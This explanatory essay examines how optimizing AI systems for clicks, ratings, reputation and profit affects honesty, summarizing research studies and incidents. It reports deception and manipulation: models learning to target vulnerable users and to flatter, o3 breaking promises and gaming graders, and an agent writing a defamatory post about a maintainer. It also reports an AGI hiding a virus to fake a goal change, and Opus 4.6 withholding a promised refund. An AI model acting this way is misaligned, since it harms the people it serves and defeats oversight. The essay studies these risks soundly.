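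*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. They installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds for a week, after a three-day baseline. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts further down for some users and added more of them for others. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness while using the feed. People who saw more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. These emotional effects were no longer significant after the experiment.

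Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time on the platform. If that result holds, platforms could spare people some anger without losing much engagement. But the experiment could have missed a small loss of engagement, which can matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Researchers have shown that recommender systems on real platforms do some harm by users' own account, though the harm is modest and mostly concerns politics. This harm doesn't necessarily make users' lives worse overall. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing after seven weeks.

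### Changing what people want

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment also provides the best evidence that a real feed can change its users. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This effect is small by the usual conventions, but people use these platforms for much longer than seven weeks.

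Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people were already following accounts the algorithm had shown them. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who hadn't. The same mechanism could explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

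People did not significantly change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other side. A summary from the University of St. Gallen suggests that such identities may take longer to change than opinions on current issues. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings about the other party, by changing how many hostile posts they saw. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of change in US polarization. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

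In four experiments on imitation YouTube sites with nearly 9,000 people, however, more slanted recommendations had no detectable short-term polarizing effect on attitudes (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so this doesn't conflict with an effect that takes weeks and depends on whom people follow.

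The evidence from X shows that a real feed can change people's opinions and the accounts they follow. It doesn't show user tampering, because nobody has shown that X's algorithm picked posts for their effect on users' later clicks. These changes could be a side effect of ranking posts by engagement or reflect the preferences of the platform's owner.

Changes in what people want are hard to measure because clicks depend on both a person's interests and what is on offer. If someone clicks on more political posts this month, she may care more about politics, the feed may contain better political posts, or an election may be coming. Surveys avoid some of this problem, but researchers have to follow people for a long time to detect slow changes. The effects may also be too small for academic experiments to detect. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this practical limit in *Algorithmic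 recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study.

It is also hard to find people whom a feed hasn't already influenced. In the experiment on X, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The others had chosen the chronological feed, and people who make that choice may react to an algorithm differently from other users.

Proving user tampering would be harder still. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, researchers would have to compare a recommender with one that had learned in a world where recommendations don't affect anyone's interests, which is possible only in a simulation. A platform could get closer than outside researchers can by randomly assigning some users to a system that learns only from the next click and others to one that learns from long-run engagement, then comparing how much the two groups' interests had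 changed after a year.

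## Votes and ratings: training models to win approval

Recommenders learn from clicks, but people often click on things they dislike. Votes and ratings seem better to learn from because they record people's judgements. Someone who clicked on a post because it made her angry can still give it one star. But she can only judge by what she believes, so a falsehood that convinces her can earn as high a rating as the truth.

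### How a judgement becomes a reward

Suppose raters compare two answers, Canberra and Sydney, to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A rater who thinks the capital is Sydney picks the wrong answer, and training then makes the model more likely to give it. A rater who knows it is Canberra has the opposite effect, so the real capital affects training only through what raters know.

The model can lead the rater to think that Sydney is Australia's capital, for example by adding a confident paragraph about Sydney's parliament, even though the capital is still Canberra.

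Developers can't pay people to judge every answer, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. But the reward model also learns the raters' mistakes.

A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, needs no reward model. The model writes several messages, judges vote on them, and the model trains to imitate the winner. Training minimizes

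L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

where a is the source material, m_y is the message that most judges preferred, and π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that a model with settings θ writes that message. E stands for an average over many examples. Reducing L makes winning messages more likely, and nothing in the formula depends on whether those messages are true. Majority voting also throws away disagreement. If 11 of 20 judges fall for a false claim and nine see through it, the model trains on the false message exactly as if all 20 had believed it.

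### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models learn when they compete for approval. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that drives everyone to sacrifice what they value.

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three arenas. In the sales arena, a model wrote a pitch based on an Amazon description of an electronic product. In the election arena, it wrote a campaign statement based on the biography of a real congressional candidate. In the social media arena, it wrote a post about a news article. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source. Each arena had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

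Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts, and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. El and Zou trained some copies with rejection fine-tuning and others with a method they call text feedback, which also teaches the model to predict what all 20 characters thought. Unlike a vote, which records only the winning pitch, a written comment can show which sentence persuaded a customer.

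An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time. After training with text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of sales contests, 54.9% of elections and 52.4% of social media contests. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%, respectively. Rejection fine-tuning produced slightly smaller gains on average.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before training and after text feedback.

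| Arena and type of harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a detail missing from the product description. In another example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

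The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look more dramatic. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are in percentage points above an even contest, but the increases in harm are percentages of starting rates that were mostly low. The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. For example, the 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback.

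That 14.0% increase is about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. When El and Zou ran the detector three times on the untrained Llama's pitches, its count varied by about eight, so this increase could easily be chance. The increases in Qwen's disinformation on social media and in both models' populist language are much larger than the variation between runs.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

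El and Zou checked the sales result by showing 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy, close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers. Each participant made about 24 choices, so this is weaker evidence than choices from 925 separate people would be, and nobody spent any money. The study also did not test whether participants would have noticed which pitches were false.

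People also checked the detectors on 20 messages for each type of harm, and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for every type except encouraging unsafe acts, where they agreed on 16. But the detectors' criteria are rather narrow. The disinformation detector checks only whether a message contains numbers that aren't in the source, so it misses false claims without numbers and flags correct statistics that the source doesn't include. The populism detector looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which plenty of honest candidates use.

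The simulated audience is also odd, since it includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the models' gains were as large or larger, but the harm was less consistent. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose by nearly a fifth on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

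A comparison with a model trained on messages picked at random would also help. El and Zou compare their trained models only with untrained ones, and fine-tuning might make a small model less careful about its instructions whichever messages it imitates. Their results are good evidence that a model can become less truthful while winning approval, but weaker evidence that the pursuit of approval caused all of the decline.

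### Changing real people's political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI with real audiences, with 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Persuasive conversations moved their ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed about 36% to 42% of the change.

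The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open Llama models. It raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect, and personalizing the arguments added less than one point.

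The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims tended to be less accurate. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Prompting GPT-4o to focus on information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

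The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Training models to persuade could still spread falsehoods if the models run out of good facts and listeners don't penalize them for inventing some.

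In a companion study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues (2025), brief chats with AI chatbots moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, according to Science News. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary warning that such chatbots can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". It adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

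Newer models are more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. About eight more hours of coaching, including practice against the same AI, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

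Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

### Changing a survey answer and changing a vote

A system that seeks votes may not gain any by raising people's support for a policy on a 100-point scale. For example, someone who moves from 20 to 35 still opposes the policy.

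The effect on people's opinions also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for a campaign that can talk to voters the day before an election.

In a separate study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did. They asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. In two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

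But the methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was only 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. In the second experiment, information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, where it added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, which included helping people plan how they would act and asking for small commitments, added 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

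A system trained on survey answers might learn to overwhelm opponents with facts, while one trained on votes might learn to find its supporters and get them to the polls. Helping supporters vote could be a service to them, but it could also lead the system to ignore everyone it can't mobilize.

People also have to have the conversation in the first place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 US registered voters used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

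The eight weeks of stealth moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about paying everyone $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The open conversation shifted 21% of the hypothetical votes, while stealth shifted 1%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But this lack of mentions doesn't explain the whole difference. The estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained debate.

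These results make quiet mass persuasion look harder than the earlier experiments suggested. They don't rule it out, because the chatbot followed cautious written instructions and nobody had trained it to persuade. A system rewarded for votes over many elections might discover better openings. A shift of one percentage point is small but could decide a close election. None of these experiments observed how anyone voted in a real election.

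### Ratings from users

An assistant that learns from its users' ratings can earn approval in every conversation, not only political ones. The obvious danger is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception when these earned positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

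Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a company checks 50 conversations at random and 2% of users are vulnerable, the sample has a 36% chance of including none of them. The average rating wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the manipulated users also give high ratings. The experiment used older models and simulated users, so it shows what training on ratings can produce but gives little evidence of how often this happens in real products.

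In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

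OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But the episode does show that user approval is a weak check for sycophancy, since users may like being flattered.

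### Pleasing an automated grader

When users rate an assistant, it is trained to please the same people it is supposed to help. Much of today's reinforcement learning instead uses an automated grader, such as a program that runs tests on code, so a model can score well while failing the user.

Højmark and colleagues, whose versions of o3 broke promises when they believed the grader rewarded it, also tested preferences unrelated to honesty. In some of their invented documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of those other parties conflicted, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that the models had become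 more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority they had read about.

The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Learning to cheat may strengthen the tendency. When Højmark and colleagues trained another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its tests, the average shift in its behaviour towards what the grader wanted rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

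No person has to respond to an automated grader's score, but a model that has learned to work out what the grader rewards could do the same with human judges. It might then give accurate answers to careful raters and pleasing answers to careless ones, and its developers would see high ratings from both.

### Whether evolution has made people hard to manipulate

Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) sets out an objection to worries of this kind. People have always had reasons to manipulate each other, and anyone who was easy to manipulate would have lost food, allies and mates. Evolution should therefore have made people fairly resistant, and there may be few new ways for a machine to manipulate them.

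Some of the evidence fits. In the contest with debaters, the AI moved people about 14 points, compared with nearly 10 for the coached debaters, which is a real but limited advantage. Most of the change faded within months. People are also quite good at noticing that someone wants to persuade them. In the stealth experiment, users found the persuasive chatbot more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Similarly, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot correcting misconceptions about economics was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

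People are much worse at noticing false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, the answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Suspicion of a speaker's motives may have worked well enough among people who knew each other and could make only a limited number of claims in a conversation. It is less useful against an unfamiliar AI that makes an average of 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour, as the one in this study did.

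Evolution also couldn't have made people immune to persuasion without making them unable to learn from each other. And a population can resist persuasion on average while some of its members are lonely, ill or desperate. Williams and Carroll's models learned to treat vulnerable users differently even when only one user in 50 was vulnerable.

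## Reputation: earned trust and manufactured trust

People often can't tell whether a single claim is true, but they can remember who misled them and stop dealing with that person. A baker who sells stale bread as fresh makes a little extra today but may lose a customer who would have come back every week for years. As long as he expects customers to notice and leave, he has reason to be honest even if he doesn't care about them. Reputation is therefore the best example in support of the view that an agent can behave well just because it wants a claim on cooperation.

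### When honesty pays

Suppose a relationship with a customer is worth m to a seller in each period. As with the recommenders, a discount factor, here called D, makes each period count for less than the one before it. All the future periods together are then worth

Dm + D²m + D³m + … = Dm/(1 − D)

Cheating once brings in an extra gain, g, right now. With probability d, the customer finds out and leaves for good. The average cost of cheating is therefore d times the value of the future, and honesty pays when

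g ≤ d·D·m/(1 − D)

With m = 10 and D = 0.9, future profits are worth 90. If the customer has an even chance of catching the seller, honesty is more profitable unless cheating gains the seller more than 45, which is over four times the profit from a normal period. If the customer catches only one cheat in 20, the limit drops to 4.5. A seller who plans to cheat in every period until someone notices faces the same limits.

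A reputation strengthens this protection because customers can warn each other. Suppose the seller has 20 such customers, and they all leave if any of them catches it cheating. The seller now risks losing future business worth 1,800, so even if a customer notices only one cheat in 20, cheating one customer pays only if it gains more than 90. If the seller cheats all 20 at once, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them notices (assuming they notice independently), and it would have to gain about 58 from each to break even. By this reasoning, an AI system that serves millions of people has a lot to lose if one lie is exposed.

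The condition also implies that reputation won't help if customers almost never discover the cheating, because d is then close to zero and so is the limit. This could be a serious problem for chatbots, since the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment could hardly tell how many false claims they had heard.

Easily replaced identities have a similar effect. If a seller can reopen under another name, getting caught only means having to start again. If starting again is equivalent to a loss of 4, a seller with an even chance of getting caught comes out ahead on average by cheating for any gain above 2.

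Neither side has future cooperation to lose in the final round, so if both know which round is last, honesty can break down in every round. If the last is round ten, neither side expects honesty then, so nothing they do in round nine can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to round nine and each round before it. An uncertain ending does less damage but still weakens the incentive to be honest. If the relationship has a 50% chance of ending after each period for some unrelated reason, D effectively falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the limit of 45 falls to about 4.

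A single gain can also be worth more than any reputation. The seller in the first example can lose at most 90, so stealing 1,000 is profitable even if detection is certain. For a very capable AI, the gain might be a position in which it no longer needs anybody's trust.

### Buying a reputation

All of this assumes that people learn about a seller from what the seller does. On Amazon, sellers can also pay for positive reviews. Fake reviews used to come from bots or hired writers, which were detectable because they posted short reviews in bursts. Now a real customer buys the product, posts a positive review, sends the seller proof, and gets the money back through a service such as PayPal. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports that Amazon delisted only 0.1% of the products that solicited such reviews, and that new reviews quickly replaced any it removed. If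 delisting were the only risk, the seller in the first example would lose 0.09 on average by cheating, compared with a normal profit of 10.

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated how fake reviews affect the market. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, they tracked 1,500 products whose sellers had solicited fake reviews on private Facebook pages, along with close competitors. The sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average. Honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer, even though they cut their prices.

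Shoppers know that fake reviews exist, but this doesn't help them much. In the study, people repeatedly trusted products with fake reviews and suspected honest products, and reading the reviews didn't make them more accurate. They distrusted five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of manipulation, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is one of the better signs that a rating is credible. So an honest seller with an excellent product can lose sales because its rating looks too good. In the condition above, fakes therefore also lower m for honest sellers, who gain less from having behaved well.

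Lower prices on honest products benefit consumers, but losses from bad purchases cancel the gain. Gandhi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to misinformation rather than mistrust, because mistrust makes ratings less influential and forces sellers to compete harder on price.

Amazon has mixed incentives to remove fake reviews. In the researchers' model, fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but quietly removing them costs it the most revenue in the short run, because it loses the inflated sales while shoppers who don't know about the removals stay suspicious. The platform could instead manufacture trust in its own ratings. As UCLA Anderson Review describes it, the platform would make the most money by convincing the public that it polices fakes strictly while blocking only enough of them to seem credible.

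A large fine can deter people even when they are unlikely to be caught. In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. If a fake review is worth $50 to a seller, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full penalty is roughly enough to make it unprofitable. But the regulator has to find the seller, and a seller who uses a disposable name may never pay.

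Sellers can also improve their relative standing by damaging a competitor's reputation. *Combat AI With AI* (2023), a paper on machine-written restaurant reviews, cites earlier research on merchants who post fake negative reviews of competing products. This works even if nobody thinks better of the merchant, since shoppers usually choose the best option they can see.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

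In February 2026, an AI agent tried something similar on a person who had rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) gives the victim's account. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free graph-drawing library that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets language models act with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it.

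The agent then looked through his past contributions and his personal information online, and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Some details in the post were made up. In a second post, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

The attack failed to get the code accepted, and the agent later apologized. But about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Those readers were missing a lot of context. Shambaugh had written up the improvement as an exercise for new programmers, and the maintainers later decided it wasn't worth making.

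It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand, and said a typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, so it may have written some of the wording itself.

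Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. The timing supports the first explanation, since the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of regular activity that continued day and night. However, no outsider has seen the agent's full logs, and the anonymous operator has a reason to play down their own part.

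As far as anyone knows, the agent's job was to fix scientific software, not to win a reputation. It attacked Shambaugh's reputation as a means, as instrumental convergence would suggest, although a model imitating angry posts from its training data might do the same without any plan. The attack was public and certain to be detected, but the agent's own reputation didn't restrain it because neither it nor its operator had much to lose. Shambaugh makes the same point, noting that such an agent is untraceable, easy to edit and endlessly easy to copy.

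He contrasts it with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. The site took the article down and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized. Its readers knew whom to blame, and it needed them to come back. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that would let people identify agents and trace them to the operators responsible, which, in terms of the condition, would give those operators an m worth protecting.

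### An AGI that maximizes trust

If honesty often improves a reputation, designers might try making trust the objective. One proposal is to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and give it the goal of maximizing the total trust people place in it over time. A farsighted system would have a strong reason not to lie, because it could lose decades of trust if a lie were exposed. It would also have a reason to keep people alive, since only living people can trust it, and perhaps to reconcile hostile groups so that all of them could trust it.

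Critics reply that a system will game whatever measure of trust it receives, once it can do so confidently. It could drug people, or tell them only the facts that make it look good. Getting caught may also damage its reputation less than the proposal assumes, because many people keep supporting a political leader they know is a liar if they think he is on their side. The details of the measure matter a great deal, since a score that worked like an average rating on a website would stay at five stars even if everyone died.

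Supporters of the idea concede that they have left out the hard part, defining trust in a way that excludes such tricks. They suggest combining several indicators, including whether people follow the AGI's recommendations, but people also follow the recommendations of a skilled fraud.

One advantage of the proposal is that g and m in the repeated-dealing condition are both amounts of trust for this system, so it has no reason to betray people for money alone. But it would still gain from any lie that won more trust than it could expect to lose through exposure, and a more capable system could make exposure very unlikely. Rewarding only *justified* trust would fix this, but designers would then need a way to tell whether the AGI deserved to be trusted, and if they had one, they could reward trustworthiness directly.

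*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) argues that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance. Language models can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they are competent, and people may delegate more to them as a result. Trust is a person's belief that a system is good enough at a task, and relying on the system is warranted if that belief is true.

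Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer ends up with 20 mistakes. A second assistant also gets 80 right, but it marks 25 answers as doubtful, including all 20 wrong ones, and the user checks those and corrects the errors. This user accepts only 75 answers on trust but ends up with no mistakes. A score based on acceptance would favour the first assistant, though the second is more useful.

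Mirsky and colleagues would instead judge a system by whether people delegate, check and step in when they should. That seems right, but it requires tasks where someone can eventually establish the correct answer. It would be much harder to apply to advice about a career or a marriage, where people may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

### Promises that last only while they pay

A promise is the simplest way to ask for trust, and the condition suggests that a purely self-interested agent will keep one only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. People sometimes do better than that, returning lost wallets and repaying friends who have no way to make them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers an evolutionary explanation. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future,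 and natural selection had trouble producing people who kept their word just when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily.

The MIRI researchers doubt that training would happen to give an AI the same shortcut. Without it, a superintelligence that no one could punish would have no reason to honour a deal it made when it was weak. They note that even human honour has often failed when one side became much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist them.

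They accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers train them to talk like honourable people. The evidence so far is mixed. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This fits the idea that the model kept its word as long as it expected a reward for doing so, but that version had received no safety training.

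### Changing goals to become trustworthy

An AGI might instead make itself trustworthy because it needs partners. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the possibility, which Bostrom also raised, that an agent could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. In their example, an AGI promises Alice a reward if she plays nicely. The AGI would gain nothing by rewarding her afterward, so she doesn't believe the promise and plays meanly. Both would do better if the AGI could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking its word.

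They give three conditions that would usually have to hold. The AGI must expect the change to serve its present goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. Such a change could work where reputation fails, because an agent that stops needing other people has no more reason to protect its reputation, but its changed goals would remain. In their example, a paperclip maximizer that is still weak comes to care about its programmers and then about humanity, because people would otherwise switch it off. When it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

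Such an agent needn't be kind, or even always honest. The technique that makes its promises believable would also make its threats believable, which could help it blackmail people. In a negotiation over $100, an agent that truly couldn't bear to receive less than $80 would probably get $80. Miller and colleagues also point out that an agent known to be incapable of lying can have trouble keeping a secret, since its silence suggests that the truth is bad.

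The biggest problem is that the AGI would serve its original goals even better by pretending to change than by changing. Miller and colleagues imagine it hiding a computer virus that later restores those goals. They expect its partners to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the AGI to help them find it by making its goals easier to read.

Agents that can read each other's code might manage this. The MIRI researchers describe a program called FairBot, which plays a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate with each other.

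People can't yet read an AI's mind very well, and an AI clever enough to design a test of its own honesty might also be clever enough to design one it could pass while lying. The MIRI researchers compare humanity to someone paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should be at least 80% sure the car works, and the salesman's promises don't help if dishonest salesmen make the same ones. A mechanic's inspection would help, but an inspection of an AI would have to reveal how it will behave after it has become much more capable.

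## Money from customers and suppliers: AI business agents

AI agents can now find suppliers, haggle over prices and answer complaints with little human help, so researchers can watch what they do when their objective is money. The most detailed evidence comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. Its developer, the company Andon Labs, tests AI agents by putting them in charge of simulated and real businesses.

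### A simulated year in business

The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. If it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Otherwise, its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

Some of the simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal. Deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

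The model can raise its balance by choosing better products, but also by changing what people believe. A supplier that thinks a rival charges less may lower its price, and if a customer gives up on a $3.50 refund, the money stays in the model's account.

According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model will be judged "solely" on its bank balance and is "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits". Unlike the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, which learned from simulated shoppers' choices, these models are not trained on the bank balance. They receive the objective as an instruction and pursue it with whatever habits their developers' training gave them.

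### What the models did in 2026

In February, Opus 4.6 set a record with an average balance of $8,018, up from the previous best of $5,478 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one run, a customer called Bonnie asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar. Opus 4.6 promised her $3.50 and didn't send it. In the reasoning that Anthropic reproduces, the model considered telling her the payment was on its way, rejected that as dishonest, and then thought, "Let me just not respond - she'll probably give up." It then decided to pay, but changed its mind on the grounds that every dollar mattered.

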